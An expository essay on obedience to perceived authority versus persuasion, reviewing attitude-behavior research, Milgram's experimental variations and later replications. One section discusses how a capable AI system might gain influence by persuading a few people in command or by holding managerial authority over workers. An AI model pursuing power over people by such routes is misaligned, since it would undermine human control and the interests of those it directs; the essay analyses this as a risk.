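# Obedience to perceived authority without persuasion

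## Obeying an order and being persuaded

Obedience here means doing what an instruction says because of the position of whoever gives it. For example, a manager tells a shop assistant to refuse a customer's request for a refund. The assistant thinks the customer deserves the money and says so, but the manager repeats the instruction and the assistant turns the customer away. The assistant has obeyed the manager while still believing that the customer deserves the refund.

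Persuasion can lead to the same refusal. It means changing what a person believes or wants, by argument, evidence or appeal, so that the person acts on the changed view. If the manager had pointed out that the customer had plainly worn the coat for a month, and the assistant had come to agree that the shop owed nothing, the manager's rank would have had little to do with the refusal. Conformity differs from both obedience and persuasion. A conforming assistant refuses refunds because everyone else on the shop floor does, with no instruction from above.

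Endorsement is the assistant's own judgment that the refusal is right. Legitimacy is the assistant's belief that the manager has the right to decide about refunds. People often think an order is wrong but believe that the person giving it is entitled to give it. That belief can also be mistaken. The assistant may refuse the refund just the same for a stranger who has borrowed the manager's badge, which is why researchers speak of perceived authority.

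In *Between Past and Future*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1961) distinguished authority from both force and persuasion. She argued that someone who has to use force has already lost authority, and that "where arguments are used, authority is left in abeyance," because arguing with people treats them as equals, whereas command and obedience presuppose a hierarchy that both sides accept as right. The distinction is less clear in ordinary working life, where managers give reasons along with their orders and the assistant may half believe them. Still, it suggests a rough test, which is whether the person would have done the same on hearing the same words from someone with no standing.

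### The gap between attitudes and acts

It would be natural to assume that people mostly do what they think right, so that anyone who wants to direct them must first change what they think. Psychologists have doubted this for a long time. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled across the United States with a Chinese couple, stopped at about 250 hotels and restaurants, and met a single refusal. When he later wrote to the same businesses, more than nine in ten of the proprietors who replied said that they would not accept Chinese guests. (The person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the front desk, so the contrast is less clean than it looks.)

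*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports an average correlation of .30 between people's attitudes to an act and whether they later perform it, across 426 studies. A correlation of 1 would mean that attitudes predicted behavior perfectly. At .30, attitudes account for about 9 percent of the differences between people in what they do. Intentions, meaning decisions to act, predict behavior better, with an average correlation of .42 across 465 studies, but more than four fifths of the differences are still due to other causes.

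Experiments can show what happens when somebody changes a person's mind, which correlations cannot. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) collected 47 experiments that succeeded in strengthening people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36. Changing people's minds therefore does change their behavior, but only about half as much as it changes their intentions, and many people who come to accept a view never act on it.

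This research supports only the weaker claim that what people think leaves much of what they do undecided, so something else could decide it. It doesn't show that people obey orders they dislike. Much of it concerns exercise, diet and the like, where nobody is giving orders and the gap between thought and action comes from effort, competing goals or second thoughts.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split within persuasion itself. Chatbots talked with British adults about real petitions, and in the larger of two experiments the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Yet the chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying information about the issue changed opinions the most and increased signing the least. Opinions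 shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. The participants were paid to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort. With only fifteen conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the study could also have missed a modest link between the two effects. Still, getting people to act and getting them to agree seem to be partly separate tasks, even for a speaker with no authority over them.

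### Three kinds of compliance

Discussions of obedience tend to run together people in very different states of mind.

Some people obey an order even though they believe the act is wrong. The best-known examples come from Stanley Milgram, a Yale psychologist who in the early 1960s told volunteers to give what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger. Uzelac and Yang, in *Obedience to Authority*, describe distressed participants who trembled, stuttered and laughed nervously, and some who tried to help the victim by stressing the correct answers. Psychologists still disagree about why so many carried on. Milgram thought that people under authority stop feeling responsible (the "agentic state"), while a rival account, "engaged followership", holds that they identify with the authority's purpose and think it worthwhile. If the rival account is right, some of Milgram's participants endorsed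 more of what they did than their distress suggests.

Other people comply because someone has deceived them about who is asking or what the act does. A clerk sends money to a fraudster who poses as the finance director. An engineer switches off a live machine because a contractor said the switch controlled a test machine. Both may have clear consciences, since sending money at the real director's request or switching off a test machine would be fine.

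*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents steer one another, usefully separates persuasion from deception. The word "persuasion" could be stretched to cover both, since a liar also changes a belief. But a persuader supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning. A deceiver needs other skills, namely spotting what the target cannot check and keeping a false story consistent. The clerk has a false belief about who the sender is, but nobody has argued that sending money to a criminal is a good idea.

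Some people never consider whether they agree with an instruction, because it is routine. A payroll officer runs the monthly file without asking whether each deduction is fair. The usual textbook definition of obedience fits this case badly because it requires a command, which Milgram held must include an insistence that the act be done. *Obedience without orders* (Gibson, 2019) argues that the definition is at fault. Gibson transcribed a recording of one of Milgram's participants, who had to press the protesting victim's hand onto a metal plate to deliver the shock. This participant continued to the highest shock level without any open resistance, and the experimenter never gave a direct order, only an occasional "please continue". Gibson proposes defining obedience as submission to the requirements of an authority, with or without an order, and treats an explicit order as a sign that the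 institution's control is weakening.

Gibson also argues, less convincingly, that the laboratory, the apparatus and the scientific setting had already persuaded the participant before anyone spoke. If persuasion includes everything about a situation that leads people to go along with it, then obedience is a kind of persuasion and the two can't be contrasted. The setting did convey that this was proper science and that the experimenter was in charge, which is a belief about legitimacy. But it did not persuade the participant, in the narrower sense used here, that giving the shocks was right. This distinction is a narrow one, and some real cases will be hard to classify.

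Only the person who judges an act wrong and does it anyway is obeying against conscience. The deceived clerk approves of a different act from the one the clerk is performing, and the payroll officer has not considered whether the act is right. These differences matter a great deal for blame and for working out what might have stopped the act, but much less to whoever wanted it done, who in each case did not have to persuade anyone that it was right. A single person can also move between these states, as when the clerk notices something odd about the director's message, has doubts, and pays anyway.

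### What gives an authority its hold

In 1959 the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven listed five bases of one person's power over another. A manager can reward people and can punish them. People may also believe that the manager has a right to direct them ("legitimate power"), may like or identify with the manager ("referent power"), or may think that the manager knows best ("expert power"). Raven later added a sixth base, information, where the content of the message influences people and would do so equally well in an unsigned note. This sixth base is nearly pure persuasion. Expert power is harder to classify, because a patient who takes a doctor's word acquires a new belief, but does so because of who is speaking. The sociologist Max Weber was more interested in how such power becomes stable. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power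 as the probability of carrying out one's will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. He then distinguished three grounds on which people accept authority as legitimate: tradition, a leader's personal charisma, and legal rules. Legal authority belongs to the office, so charm and eloquence may help someone get a post but aren't needed to exercise its authority. A clerk obeys the finance director because the company's rules give directors that power, and will obey a new director whom the clerk has never met from the first day, within the limits the rules set.

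### Why the distinction matters for AI

The distinction matters to an argument about how much influence a very capable AI system could have over people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists persuasion among the skills that would help an AI agent reach its goals, and compares a superhuman persuader to an adult who talks a child into something against the child's interests. According to the paper, the danger is greatest where a few people hold most of the power.

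Skeptics reply that persuasion has a limit. *Levels of superpersuasion*, a forum post, quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence, however great, could write ten words that would make him kill himself. The post itself argues that bandwidth limits persuasion. A superhuman chess program with half its pieces missing loses to a mediocre player, and an AI system that can only send text or sound may be similarly handicapped, however clever it is. Much everyday persuasion also depends on having something to offer, such as money, status or company. The post puts the likely limit at roughly the level of history's most charismatic leaders, perhaps multiplied across many listeners and tailored to each. If that is right, and an AI system can influence people only by persuading them, its influence is limited too.

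The evidence on the ceiling is mixed. According to Bocconi University's summary of a study of single 200-word messages, making models larger added little persuasive power once they could write a clear, relevant argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. A lack of opportunity seems to explain much of the weak result, since 40 percent of the people assigned to covert persuasion never had a conversation in which the policy came up.

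AI systems can be more persuasive than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world championship debaters, among others, and found that the AI systems were reliably more persuasive. They were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Their advantage seems to have come from delivering more information faster, since coached experts could tie with an AI system that had to write at human speed and length. Even so, the AI systems were far from able to make anyone do anything.

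*Slightly super persuasion will do*, another forum post replying to the skeptics, grants that there is a limit to how persuasive AI can be. It suggests that an AI system would need to persuade only a few people who already command others, such as the head of a company. Their subordinates would then follow instructions from someone they already obeyed. The AI system might even hold such a position itself, as some already do in junior management. *Levels of superpersuasion* concedes much of this, accepting that an AI system that was very good at running a company or a government could have a lot of power to make people do things without being exceptionally persuasive.

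The skeptic can still reply that somebody has to give the machine a position of authority, and that this may take difficult persuasion. Subordinates can also stall, leak, resign or ask a colleague whether an instruction is genuine, and they may not accept that a machine has the same right to command them as a human manager. How much these obstacles would limit a machine's authority depends on how often people refuse an authority they accept, and on whether they accept one that is not human. Experiments on AI persuasion provide little evidence on either question, because the chatbots in them had no authority over the people they talked to.

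## Milgram's experiments and the conditions in which people refused

Milgram ran his experiments between August 1961 and May 1962, nearly all of them at Yale. The best-known result is that about two thirds of ordinary adults went all the way to what they believed was a dangerous electric shock. But Milgram ran 23 versions, and the share who went all the way ranged from none to more than nine in ten. In fourteen versions, it was less than half.

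### The procedure

Milgram recruited men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and nearby towns, through a newspaper advertisement and letters, for what he described as a study of memory and learning. They included postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and laborers. Each received $4.50, and the experimenter told them the money was theirs whatever happened after they arrived (Milgram, 1963, *Behavioral Study of Obedience*).

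Each man met a mild-mannered accountant of 47 who posed as another volunteer but was a confederate, meaning an actor working for the researchers. The experimenter, a biology teacher in a gray technician's coat, explained that psychologists knew very little about how punishment affects learning, and had the two men draw slips to decide who would teach and who would learn. Both slips were marked "Teacher", so the real volunteer always became the teacher. The experimenter then strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room, attached an electrode to his wrist, and said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.

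The teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels beneath them went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only XXX. He received a 45-volt shock as a sample, the only real shock anyone got. He then read out pairs of words, such as "blue box", and tested the learner by giving him the first word and four possible partners. The learner answered by pressing a button that lit a lamp, and he followed a fixed schedule that made about three answers in four wrong. After each mistake, the teacher had to move up one switch, announce the voltage and press the switch.

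The learner's protests came from a tape, so every teacher in a given version heard the same ones. In the usual script he grunted at 75 volts, shouted at 120 that the shocks were becoming painful, and at 150 demanded to be let out. By 270 volts he was screaming. At 300 he refused to answer any more questions, and after 330 he fell silent. The experimenter told teachers to treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on.

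When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four "prods" in order. He said "Please continue", then that the experiment required it, then that it was "absolutely essential" to go on, and finally, "You have no other choice". If the teacher still refused, the session ended. If he gave in, the experimenter started again from the first prod the next time he balked. The prods contain almost no argument, but the procedure isn't entirely free of persuasion. The experimenter repeated his assurance about tissue damage to anyone who worried about injury, which gave them a false reason to think the act less harmful than it looked.

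Participants counted as fully obedient if they pressed the last switch, at 450 volts, even if they had protested along the way. Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes an unemployed man, under the name Fred Prozi, who said at 180 volts that he wasn't going to kill the man in there and asked who would take responsibility. He later begged the experimenter to check on the learner, who he feared was dead. But once the experimenter had accepted responsibility, Prozi continued to 450 volts, so he counted as fully obedient. Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician in a version with female teachers, stopped at 210 volts. When the experimenter told her that she had no other choice, she answered that they were there of their own free will.

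The experimenter didn't always keep to the script. *The Milgram Experiment No One (in philosophy) is Talking About* (Athanassoulis, 2022) draws on later research in Milgram's archive, which found that the experimenter sometimes told a participant to continue as many as 26 times, and once switched the machine back on after a participant had turned it off. He seems to have become more coercive over the months. Some people Milgram counted as obedient may therefore have refused often enough to end the session under the published rules.

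### What people expected and what they did

Milgram described the procedure to audiences of psychiatrists, students and middle-class adults without telling them the outcome. All 110 people he asked to predict their own behavior said they would stop at some point. He also asked for predictions about a hundred Americans of various ages and occupations. The psychiatrists predicted that most would go no further than 150 volts, about 4 percent would reach 300, and about one in a thousand would press the last switch. Fourteen Yale psychology students predicted, on average, that 1.2 percent would press it.

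In the experiment that Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men pressed the last switch, marked 450 volts. The learner in that version did not protest aloud, but he pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts and then went quiet. Nobody stopped before the pounding began. Five men stopped right after he first pounded, and nine more stopped over the next five switches. When asked how painful the last shocks had been, participants most often picked the top of a 14-point scale, though later researchers have disputed how many of them believed the shocks were painful.

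Because pounding may have been too vague a protest, Milgram gave the learner the spoken protests described above, and 25 of 40 participants still went to the end. He then moved the experiment to a plainer basement room and had the learner mention a heart condition beforehand and complain about his heart from 150 volts on. In this version, which became the baseline for most of the later ones, 26 of 40 went to the end.

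Milgram acknowledged that the survey respondents may have found it hard to picture the situation. But people who watched through a one-way mirror and knew every detail also kept underestimating how far participants would go. The psychiatrists were right that refusal was most likely at 150 volts, but they underestimated how many people would continue past that point.

### The variations

The counts below come from Milgram's 1974 book and from *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014), which checked them against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. The last column gives a 95 percent confidence interval by Wilson's method, which is roughly the range of true rates consistent with the count.

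| Version | Went to 450 volts | Percent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: learner in next room, heart complaint | 26 of 40 | 65 | 50–78 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40 | 26–55 |
| Teacher must force learner's hand onto the plate | 12 of 40 | 30 | 18–45 |
| Learner is a friend or relative (unpublished) | 3 of 20 | 15 | 5–36 |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5 | 12–38 |
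| Ordinary man gives the orders | 4 of 20 | 20 | 8–42 |
| Two experimenters disagree | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0–16 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10 | 4–23 |
| A fellow teacher works the switches | 37 of 40 | 92.5 | 80–97 |
| Teacher chooses the level | 1 of 40 | 2.5 | 0–13 |
| Office in Bridgeport, no tie to Yale | 19 of 40 | 47.5 | 33–63 |

When teachers chose the shock level themselves, without being ordered to raise it, their average choice was between the third and fourth switches, or around 54 volts, at which the learner had not yet made a sound. Thirty-eight of the 40 never went beyond 150 volts. This is evidence that teachers in the other versions were not simply people who liked hurting others and used the laboratory as an excuse, because such people should have picked high switches when free to choose.

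Who gave the order also mattered. In one version, the experimenter left the room on a pretext without saying which shock levels to use, and a confederate posing as another volunteer proposed raising the shock by one switch for each mistake. He insisted on this throughout and, according to the 1974 book, continually tried to persuade the participant. Sixteen of 20 participants defied him. When he then tried to work the switches himself, nearly all 16 protested, and five physically acted against him or the machine. One lifted him out of his chair and threw him across the room. Participants who defied the experimenter, by contrast, generally stayed polite.

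This comes close to the test suggested earlier, in which people hear the same words from someone with no standing. The confederate argued much more than the experimenter did, but got only about a third as many people to continue to the end. The comparison is imperfect. Milgram thought the experimenter's sudden exit made the scene less believable, and some of the experimenter's authority lingered after he left. In another, unpublished version, the experimenter explicitly put the confederate in charge of choosing the shock levels before leaving, and 11 of 20 participants went to 450 volts. This suggests that the experimenter could easily pass on his authority.

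Milgram also reversed the roles. When the learner demanded more shocks to prove his manliness and the experimenter forbade them, all 20 participants stopped. When the experimenter took the learner's place and an ordinary man ordered the shocks, all 20 stopped at the experimenter's first protest.

Obedience collapsed most completely when two experimenters disagreed. At 150 volts, one told the teacher to stop and the other told him to go on. Eighteen of 20 participants stopped at that point, one had already stopped, and one went a single switch further. Several repeatedly tried to find out which experimenter was in charge. Haslam and colleagues count four of 20 as obedient in this condition because they use a second part of the session. The first part ended at 150 volts. Calling this disobedience is a little misleading, since those who stopped at that point were also following one experimenter's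 instruction.

Disagreement between experimenters reduced obedience only when the one who objected was in a position to give orders. In a related version, two experimenters tossed a coin to decide which of them would replace a learner who had failed to turn up. At 150 volts the loser demanded to be released, as the learner did in other versions. Thirteen of 20 participants kept shocking him to the end, the same 65 percent as in the baseline.

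Fewer participants obeyed when the experimenter was out of the room, even though no one contradicted him. When he gave his first instructions in person, then left the laboratory and gave the rest by telephone, nine of 40 obeyed to the end. (Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, a textbook table, gives 20.5 percent, which is impossible with 40 participants.) Several participants gave weaker shocks than he had ordered while assuring him over the telephone that they were raising the level. They seem to have found it easier to deceive him than to refuse. When he came back into the room after a refusal, he could often get the participant to go further. In another version he left recorded instructions behind, and 15 of 40 obeyed to the end.

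The institution's reputation seems to have mattered less. Milgram rented a sparsely furnished office in a run-down commercial building in Bridgeport, under the invented name Research Associates of Bridgeport. One participant later described wondering, "How do we know that these guys are legit?" Still, 19 of the 40 participants went to 450 volts. Milgram suggested that people respond to the kind of institution more than to its standing, much as they deposit money in shabby banks as well as elegant ones.

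### The learner and the other teachers

Obedience fell step by step as the learner was brought closer, from 25 of 40 teachers when they could hear the learner through the wall to 16 when the learner was in the same room. In the most extreme version, the one in Gibson's recording, the teacher had to force the protesting learner's hand onto the shock plate from 150 volts on. Twelve of 40 continued to the last switch, less than half the baseline figure.

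Milgram never published the results of the version in which each participant brought someone he knew. Other researchers later found them among his papers at Yale. The participants had known the people they brought for at least two years. These included neighbors, workmates, a son, a nephew and a brother-in-law. One of each pair became the learner, and Milgram's team secretly told him that the shocks were fake and coached him in how to react. Only three of 20 teachers went to the end. Athanassoulis describes one teacher who suspected that the shocks were fake but refused anyway, because he wouldn't take the chance with a friend. Another tried so hard to get through the locked door that the experimenter quickly ended the session.

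Athanassoulis uses this result against philosophers who take Milgram to have shown that situations, rather than character, determine what people do. On this account, friendship is a settled disposition that held up under pressure designed to overcome it. The argument has some force, but friendship with the person in the chair is also a fact about the situation, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the same men would have shocked a stranger.

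Other teachers could make participants more or less likely to obey. In one version, two confederates acted as fellow teachers and sat beside the participant. One left the machine after the 150-volt shock and the other after 210 volts, each objecting to hurting the learner. The experimenter then ordered the participant to continue alone. Thirty-six of 40 participants refused to go to the end, compared with 14 in the version without the confederates. Most of those who refused denied that the confederates had been decisive, but four said they had been.

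When a confederate worked the switches and the participant only read out the words, 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end, although they could hear the learner's screams. Many said afterward that the responsibility belonged to the man at the switches. Milgram concluded that a destructive bureaucracy needs only a few callous people to carry out the violence, and can fill its other posts with people who would never commit it.

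Peers who urged the participant to obey made less of a difference, perhaps because so many obeyed without them. When two confederates backed the experimenter's orders, 29 of 40 participants went to 450 volts. In another version, the experimenter gave no orders about the level and two confederates proposed a higher shock each time. Only seven of 40 participants reached 450 volts. The group pressure was weak, because the shock given was always the lowest of the three proposals and the participant could therefore keep the voltage down. Still, the result suggests that pressure to conform, without a command, had much less effect than a command did.

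### How much a sample of 40 can show

When the experimenter was in the room, 65 percent of participants went to the end. The rate fell to 22.5 percent, about a third of the original, when he gave his instructions by telephone.

With 40 people in each group, that estimate is very imprecise. A 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.19 to 0.64. The drop is 42.5 percentage points, with an interval from about 21 to 59. Distance almost certainly reduced obedience, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from somewhat more than a third to about four fifths.

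Estimates from samples of 20 are even less precise. The obedience rate when an ordinary man gave the orders was 31 percent of the rate for the experimenter (20 divided by 65), with an interval from 12 to 76 percent. In the Bridgeport study, a real effect could easily have gone undetected. Obedience was 17.5 points lower there than at Yale, with an interval from a fall of 37 points to a rise of 4. Milgram correctly reported that the difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that Yale's name had no effect.

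The baseline is also uncertain. When Milgram ran the same script with a different experimenter and learner, 20 of 40 people went to the end, compared with 26 of 40 in the original group. He concluded that the change of personnel had little effect on obedience, and the difference could easily be chance. Pooling the two groups lowers the baseline from 65 to 57.5 percent. The share of baseline obedience that remained when the experimenter gave orders by telephone then rises from 35 to 39 percent. The intervals do not account for the reply rate of only about 12 percent to the recruitment letters, or for changes in the experimenter's behavior between the earlier and later versions.

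### Combining the versions

Haslam and colleagues tried to overcome the small samples by pooling 21 of the versions, leaving out two in which going on to 450 volts would have meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 people in the pooled versions, 323, or 43.6 percent, obeyed fully. This figure is lower than the famous one, but it isn't a better estimate of how obedient people are, because it is an average over whatever versions Milgram happened to run. It would have been higher if he had run more versions in which a peer worked the switches.

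The more useful part of the analysis compares the versions. The researchers coded each one on 14 features and used logistic regression, a method for estimating how each feature changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. Eight features mattered. People obeyed less when

- the experimenter gave no explicit order to raise the voltage,
- two experimenters contradicted each other,
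- the experimenter was absent,
- fellow teachers refused,
- the learner was physically closer, or
- the learner was a friend or relative.

Participants obeyed more when someone else pressed the switch. The absence of an order had the strongest effect, and textbooks rarely mention it. The learner's heart trouble, the teacher's sex and the move to Bridgeport had no detectable effect after controlling for the other features.

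The eighth feature was the experimenter's legitimacy. Unexpectedly, people obeyed somewhat more when the person in charge was a peer rather than a scientist. Haslam and colleagues suspect that this result is an artifact of features that overlapped between versions. They also argue that people seldom obeyed the ordinary man mainly because nobody had ordered them to raise the shocks. As evidence, they cite the much higher obedience to the peer whom the experimenter had put in charge.

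I wouldn't take the regression as evidence that legitimacy is unimportant. Its coding counts any peer as an illegitimate authority, but legitimacy depends on what the participant believes, and a peer appointed by the experimenter has a fair claim to it. On this simpler reading, one would expect more participants to obey the appointed peer, and they did, with 11 of 20 obeying him and four of 20 obeying the peer who appointed himself.

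Several features, such as friendship and refusing peers, each appear in only one version of the experiment, so for those features the regression adds little to a direct comparison with the baseline.

### Refusal at 150 volts

*Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Packer, 2008) examined when people refused in eight of the experiments. They were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner first asks to be released. Versions with less obedience overall also had more refusals at 150 volts, and this relationship did not appear at any other voltage. The learner's increasing expressions of pain had no such connection with refusal.

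In Milgram's baseline experiment, 82.5 percent of participants (33 of 40) continued after the learner cried out at 150 volts, according to Discover's *In Repeat of Milgram's Electric Shock Experiment, People Still Pull the Lever*. Seven had stopped by then, and only seven more stopped over the remaining 20 switches, although the learner went on to scream, complain about his heart and fall silent.

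Packer argues that those who refused thought the learner's right to end the experiment overrode the experimenter's orders. A scream shows suffering, which the experimenter had already told everyone to expect, but a demand to be let out withdraws the consent that had made the shocks seem acceptable. The 1963 version fits this explanation reasonably well, since the learner first protested at 300 volts and more people stopped at that point than at any other.

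Another of Milgram's versions fits less well with the idea that participants cared about the learner's right to leave. In it, the learner agreed to take part only if the experimenter would let him out when he asked. If participants cared about that right, stating it in advance should have made many more of them stop, but 16 of 40 still went to the end, compared with 20 of 40 in the comparison version. The samples are too small to rule out a substantial effect, but they don't show one. The learner's demand at 150 volts may have mattered mostly because it was the first clear occasion to stop, and because anyone who let it pass had no obviously better reason to stop 15 volts later.

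### What the collapses share

In the versions where obedience fell sharply, participants had an easier way to act on the judgment that the shocks were wrong. They did not need better values than people in the baseline, many of whom said the same about the shocks. When two experimenters disagreed, a participant could stop without defying authority in general. When the experimenter was on the telephone, he could refuse without facing him, or quietly cheat. After two peers had walked away, he knew that he could refuse and that nothing bad had happened to those who did. Having the learner close by instead made it harder to keep pressing the switches.

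Better arguments could conceivably have had similar effects, but Milgram did not test that systematically. He found that the experimenter, using four stock sentences, got far more people to continue to the end than a man who offered arguments but had no position of authority. The experimenter's advantage depended on being present, on nobody of equal rank contradicting him, and on dealing with each participant alone while the victim was out of sight.

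## Repeating Milgram, and the dispute over why people obeyed

Ethics committees no longer let researchers put volunteers through Milgram's full procedure. Since 2006 psychologists have mostly run shortened versions, and most participants have again obeyed. Psychologists still dispute why. One explanation is that Milgram's participants handed their judgment over to the experimenter, in which case he had no need to persuade them. Another is that they carried on because they believed in the experiment, which would mean something had persuaded them, though perhaps long before they reached the laboratory.

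### The shortened experiments

Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, used to tell his students that nobody could repeat Milgram's study. When an ABC News producer asked him to try, he copied the baseline version closely, including the words in the memory test and the experimenter's coat, but ended the session at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2007) calls this something of a "point of no return". Of Milgram's baseline participants who continued past it, 79 percent went on to 450 volts. Burger could therefore estimate how many of his own participants would have finished from how many were willing to continue, without making them listen to the learner's screams.

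Burger (2009) tested 70 adults. In the version closest to Milgram's, 28 of 40 were ready to go on after the learner demanded to be released, compared with 33 of 40 in the original. Chance could easily explain that difference, but with groups this small, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 30 percentage points to a rise of 6. The other 30 participants first watched a confederate refuse, and they obeyed about as often as the rest. This was surprising because only four of 40 had gone to the end when two fellow teachers rebelled in Milgram's version. One early refusal may influence people less than two.

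Burger's safeguards make his results harder to compare with Milgram's. A telephone interview excluded about 30 percent of applicants, and clinical psychologists then excluded more than 38 percent of those they interviewed. Together, the two stages removed over half. The researchers also told every participant at least three times that they could leave and keep their $50. The reminders probably lowered obedience, while the screening could have raised or lowered it.

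Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb, of SWPS University in Poland, have run a much longer series, with about 700 participants over nearly a decade, according to Holistic News' *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*. PsyPost's *Conducting the Milgram experiment in Poland, psychologists show people still obey* (2017) describes an early study in which 40 men and 40 women could press up to ten buttons, and 90 percent pressed all ten. Participants were three times as likely to withdraw when the learner was a woman, but only eight withdrew, too few to support a conclusion about that difference.

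In later experiments, they looked for conditions that reduce obedience. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports one in which they randomly assigned 160 people to four seating arrangements. Milgram had run his versions one after another, and had never put the teacher beside the learner with the experimenter in the next room. With the experimenter in the room, 69 of 80 people pressed all ten switches, compared with 59 of 80 when he was elsewhere. With the learner in the room, 57 of 80 did so, compared with 70 of 80 when the learner was out of sight. (The two pairs should have the same total but differ by one, so one of the counts must be slightly off.) The experimenter's presence raised full obedience by about 12 percentage points (confidence interval from almost 0 to 25), and the learner's presence lowered it by about 16 (4 to 28). The directions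 match Milgram's results, but the effects are much smaller.

Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, noted that Milgram's "teacher" only tests and punishes the learner, without teaching anything. They had half of their 80 participants spend about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables before the shocks began. Of the 40 who taught, 31 pressed all ten switches, compared with 36 of the 40 in the usual role. That difference could be due to chance. Those who had taught also needed more prompting from the experimenter, which suggests that a few minutes of cooperation made them more reluctant.

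In France, the psychologist Jean-Léon Beauvois and colleagues moved the procedure onto the set of a fake television game show. Contestants believed they were shocking another player for wrong answers, while a host gave the instructions and a studio audience watched. Unlike Burger and the Polish researchers, Beauvois's team let the session run to the last switch, at 460 volts, and about four in five contestants in the standard version pressed it. When the host left the stage, fewer than a third pressed it, although very few people took part in that version.

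### What a session that stops early can show

Burger's result supports a rough estimate that 55 percent of people would press the last switch, if 70 percent go on past the learner's demand and 79 percent of those finish. However, the 79 percent figure comes from 33 people in the 1960s, and the estimate assumes that people today would behave as those 33 did in the part of the session that nobody can now observe.

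The Polish figures are harder to compare with Milgram's because the session ends when the participant presses the tenth switch, marked 150 volts. In the original script, the learner responded to that shock by demanding to be let out, and this was where Milgram's participants were most likely to stop. Polish participants never have to decide whether to continue after such a demand, and in the 2025 teaching experiment Grzyb and Dolinski removed it from the recording. Their 90 percent therefore shows that most people will give increasingly strong shocks to someone who is crying out in pain. It isn't directly comparable with Milgram's 65 percent, or even Burger's 70, so it doesn't show that obedience has risen.

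Shortened sessions are better suited to comparing conditions, since everyone faces the same ten switches. But when nine in ten people reach the last switch, a change that would have halved obedience at 450 volts may make little measurable difference.

The replications also don't show how often people obey harmful orders in general. According to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of social psychology, historical research suggests that Milgram repeatedly adjusted his procedure to get high rates of compliance. The replications therefore repeat a situation that he designed to produce obedience.

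### Whether participants believed in the shocks

In 1968 the psychiatrist Martin Orne and the psychologist Charles Holland argued that Milgram's participants had good reason to suspect a trick. They heard a man screaming in the next room while a scientist from a respectable university sat calmly and asked for more shocks. A sensible person might conclude that the scientist knew nobody was in danger. If so, the participants were playing along with the experiment, and their obedience tells us little about whether people will harm others on command.

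In an unpublished study found in Milgram's files, his assistant Taketo Murata compared participants' belief in the shocks with the level at which they stopped. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reanalyzes that study. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who did not. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that the data came from 656 questionnaires and that believers were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. Gina Perry, the historian who found Murata's analysis, takes this to show that participants made common-sense judgments about whether the man was really suffering, and often refused in order to spare him.

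The finding weakens Milgram's headline figure, because some of the people he counted as obedient thought that they were hurting no one. But participants answered the questionnaires after learning that the shocks were fake, and those who had gone to 450 volts had an obvious motive to remember being suspicious. Milgram published the overall answers in 1974, though not Murata's breakdown. About 56 percent of participants said that they had fully believed in the shocks, and another 24 percent said that they had thought them probably real. Doubters were more likely to obey, but nearly half of those who obeyed to the end said that they had fully believed.

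Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, accept that some participants were skeptical but deny that disbelief can explain the results in general. They argue that it fits poorly with how participants behaved, in Milgram's laboratory and in the many replications, and with what they said about the experience. The trembling and pleading are hard to explain if most people thought it was an act. The steady fall in obedience as the learner came closer is also hard to explain. Being in the same room might have made the act more convincing, but that doesn't seem enough to account for the fall.

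Grzyb and Dolinski report that none of the participants in their later experiments doubted that the shocks were real, although people may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they saw through the deception. Other researchers have avoided this problem by using real shocks. In *When the brain says “No!”*, volunteers in a brain scanner heard 80 orders per session to send someone a mildly painful shock, and could refuse by pressing a different button. They earned five cents for each shock they sent, so they may have obeyed partly for the money.

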